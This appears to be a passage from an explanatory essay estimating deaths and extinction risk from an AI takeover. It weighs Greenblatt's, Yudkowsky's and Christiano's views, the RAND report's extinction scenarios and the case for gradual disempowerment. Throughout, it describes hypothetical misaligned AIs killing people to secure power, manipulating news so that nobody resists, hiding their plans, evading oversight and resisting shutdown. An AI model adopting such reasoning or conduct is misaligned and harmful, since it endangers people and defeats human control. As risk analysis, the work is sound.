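The last row covers killing to win power, killing to keep it, and deaths in failed attempts along the way. An AI might have the kind of wish described in the second row because people featured so heavily in its training, but Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

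If the three causes are independent, the probability that humanity avoids extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 percent. The resulting 22 percent chance of extinction is close to Greenblatt's total of 25 percent. In the 75 percent of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die from all causes. This adds roughly another 25 percent of humanity to the expected deaths, for a total of about half.

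### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt expects that if an AI had no reason to keep people alive, its industry would eventually kill them all. Sparing them would require the short delay mentioned earlier, probably less than a month. The loss is small because the delay would happen only once. If an AI could use its resources for a billion years, a month would be less than a ten-billionth of that time, which is consistent with Greenblatt's figure of well under a billionth of its eventual resources.

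The AI could also keep people alive using fewer resources than it would take to preserve the Earth. It could ruin the planet and house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might use only a trillionth of its resources. People could therefore survive the expansion and still lose everything outside the shelter.

He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people. It might care about them a little, or others might reward it for sparing them, such as aliens it meets later or distant civilisations that it cannot contact but whose choices it can predict. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and works. Allowing for stronger motives, and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, raises this to about 75 percent.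 The remaining 25 percent is the figure in the first row of the table.

A slight motive to keep people alive might fail if the AI is impatient. An AI that discounts the future by 1 percent a year loses about 0.08 percent of its future's value by waiting a month, which is almost a million times more than a billionth. A race between AIs could similarly increase the loss from waiting. An AI might also never get around to keeping people alive, just as human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources but have nothing to do with their main work.

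### Would an AI pay even a small price?

Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing humanity, but denies that it would therefore do so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he considers an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth would reduce its energy by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay it for something he has no interest in.

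Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. The AI would sell it only if people could use it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same sunlight. Comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein appeal to, does not guarantee this.

The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks people would be safe just because the solar system is large. It doesn't show whether an AI would want to spare them, and Yudkowsky acknowledges this, noting that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one. Greenblatt agrees that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about Greenblatt's 85 percent figure.

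A commenter on Greenblatt's post puts the chance of even a little care for humans at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The commenter gives only 1 percent to training producing it, because making an AI care about people in a way that still works for a superintelligence would take so much success in alignment that the developers would probably have prevented the takeover too. Most of the rest comes from trade with aliens, who would have to care about humans in particular and not accept a trillion other happy beings instead. Replacing the 85 percent in Greenblatt's calculation with 10 to 15 percent raises the chance that expansion kills a large share of people from about 25 percent to nearly 90.

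Christiano gives roughly even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He thinks an AI might care about people at least a little. He argues that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, would spend more than a millionth of their resources on the interests of much weaker creatures, so it would be strange to be confident that an AI would not spend even a trillionth. AIs also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well.

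One species is not much evidence, but it makes 1 percent for training look too low. But the 85 percent figure depends on what "slight care" means. An AI might prefer a universe with humans in it to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer one more galaxy to having humans. A collector who likes stamps almost as much as coins may spend all his money on coins. Greenblatt's argument requires an AI that is willing to give up a small fraction of its wealth for people, no matter how much that fraction could buy.

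### Why slight care is not enough in a conflict

An AI could have to give up far more to spare people during a takeover than during an expansion, because sparing them might make the takeover fail. Suppose an AI would give up a millionth of what it stands to gain from winning in order to keep people alive. That is a thousand times more than it needs to give up to spare them while it expands. But if killing most people would raise its chance of winning from 90 to 91 percent, sparing them would mean giving up 1 percent of what it stands to gain, which is ten thousand times more than it is willing to give up.

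Even an AI that cared a thousand times more would give up only a tenth of a percentage point of its chance of winning. Greenblatt counts care above a thousandth as a large motive and puts its likelihood at about 30 percent. He thinks such care could greatly reduce the deaths from a takeover if human survival were one of the AI's main priorities. The same reasoning applies after the AI wins if people might still overthrow it.

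The difference between deaths from expansion and deaths from conflict matters most for an AI whose goals can be satisfied with limited resources. Such an AI would have little reason to cover the Earth with factories, so it could spare people from expansion while giving up almost nothing. But it could still lose everything it cares about in a war. Most of the deaths it caused would therefore come from conflict, and humans could prevent many of them by giving it less to fear.

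Other AIs might still expand. Greenblatt notes that a rapid expansion would go ahead if even some of the AIs with power wanted it, unless the others fought them or reached an agreement. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody, so its developer considers it a failure and builds another.

Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. Like Christiano, he expects more deaths if the AI is weaker. An AI might spare people because it needs human allies for a while. Killing the last few million survivors would probably barely improve its chance of winning, which fits his estimate of only a 5 percent chance of extinction from this cause.

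### Could a war kill everyone?

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed nearly all humans in every environment they live in and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a case that humanity would go extinct has to explain both how the disaster would begin and why every attempt to intervene, adapt or survive would fail.

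The research organisation RAND looked for such a case in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, summarises their findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

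Nuclear weapons did not qualify as an extinction threat. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, they would probably produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and they could not contaminate all of the world's farmland. This is partly because there are too few warheads. Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel that a country could probably build an arsenal large enough to cause extinction if it really wanted to, according to The Debrief.

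Disease was harder to dismiss as an extinction risk, and the report did not rule it out, though it could not determine whether extinction was likely. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could kill nearly everyone it reached, but that communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to kill them some other way.

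Climate was the clearest danger in the RAND report. Ordinary warming would leave somewhere for people to live, if only near the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of far stronger greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes its statement that AI's role in such a plan is unclear.

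In all three scenarios, the AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding its plans, and survive without people to maintain it. It could also combine methods. The Sociable quotes the report's example of a less lethal pathogen followed by nuclear strikes on the places where people survived.

Vermeer's team studied only three methods of causing extinction, and asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Their conclusion that extinction is implausible unless somebody intends it may be right for these methods, but they did not study a superintelligence whose factories overheat the Earth as a side effect. Greenblatt assigns most of his extinction risk to that kind of industrial expansion, so his view and theirs conflict less than they seem to.

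The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

### Taking control without killing everyone

As titotal's example of the Sentinelese suggests, an AI that attacks people for its own safety only has to ensure that the survivors can't stop it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a research group, makes this objection to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people.

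That figure is too low for the whole campaign because it leaves out people killed in the fighting before the bombing. The Netherlands also had allies whose armies later freed it. Humanity would have no outside allies, so if it surrendered to an AI it could not overthrow, the surrender might be permanent.

The Observatory adds that an AI in control could kill everyone later, by any method and over any length of time. This weakens RAND's reassurance, because survivors could not hide from an AI that already governed them. But an AI in secure control would no longer need to kill them for its own safety, so it would do it only for another reason, such as wanting their land.

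People might not fight. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate the news and social media until nobody resisted, or steal money and hire people for whatever work it needed. A government that expected to lose could also sign one of the bargains described earlier, under which people keep about a hundredth of the resources and cannot enforce the rest of the terms.

### Losing influence without a fight

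Humanity could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Companies make what people want because people earn money and spend it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of all spending in the economy, and pay for work is about 60 percent of all income. If AIs did nearly all the work, people would lose their main source of income, and with it most of their influence over what the economy produces.

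Governments depend on people for taxes and security. States that live on oil revenue already tend to pay less attention to their citizens because they need less from them. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that goes too far may lose their support, but automated forces would remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people are richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In the more severe one, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Some obvious remedies could make matters worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but it would then no longer depend on the people it supported.

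Greenblatt's estimates cover only misaligned AIs that seize power, so they exclude this route, in which each AI might do exactly what its owner asks. Handing decisions to AIs is not in itself a catastrophe because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people may keep the right to replace the systems and change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people no longer have a realistic way to take their influence back.

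People would probably resist before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but omits feedback that would slow it, such as mass movements against AI. He also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as fear of a bank's failure can start a run that ruins a sound bank.

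Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies and states which hold back from using AI would lose to those that do not, and that AI-run security forces could stop protests before they spread. This is a serious problem for late resistance, but less so early on, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Jedlička's criticism is therefore a reason to think that a quiet and complete loss of influence is less likely and violent conflict more likely. A state run by AIs might also come to see its citizens as a threat, and it would then have the same reasons as a misaligned superintelligence to remove an obstacle.

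### What conflict adds

A rough estimate from Greenblatt's figures is that, once a takeover happens, conflict accounts for about a third of the expected deaths but less than a fifth of the extinction risk. This assumes that the wish to kill or alter people accounts for the deaths of about 6 percent of humanity on average, and that the three causes are independent. Without the deaths from the takeover itself, the average share of people killed would fall from about 50 to 34 percent, and the chance of extinction from about 22 to 18 percent.

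Conflict adds almost nothing to the chance of existential catastrophe after a takeover, because a lasting takeover is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. It affects that risk mainly by changing how likely a takeover is. The table shows how this could work, using invented probabilities. The assumed death toll is 34 percent of people for a takeover if humans are no threat, 50 percent for a takeover if they are, and 10 percent for a failed attack.

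| Situation | Chance of a lasting takeover | Chance of a failed attack | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are no threat | 10% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Humans are a threat and provoke more takeovers | 15% | 5% | 8.0% |
| Humans are a threat and usually defeat attacks | 5% | 20% | 4.5% |

In the second row, the threat from humans increases both deaths and existential risk. In the third, more people die than if humans had been harmless, but the existential risk is only half as large because most attacks fail. Surrendering quickly would save lives in either case, but it would turn an attack that humans might have defeated into a takeover.
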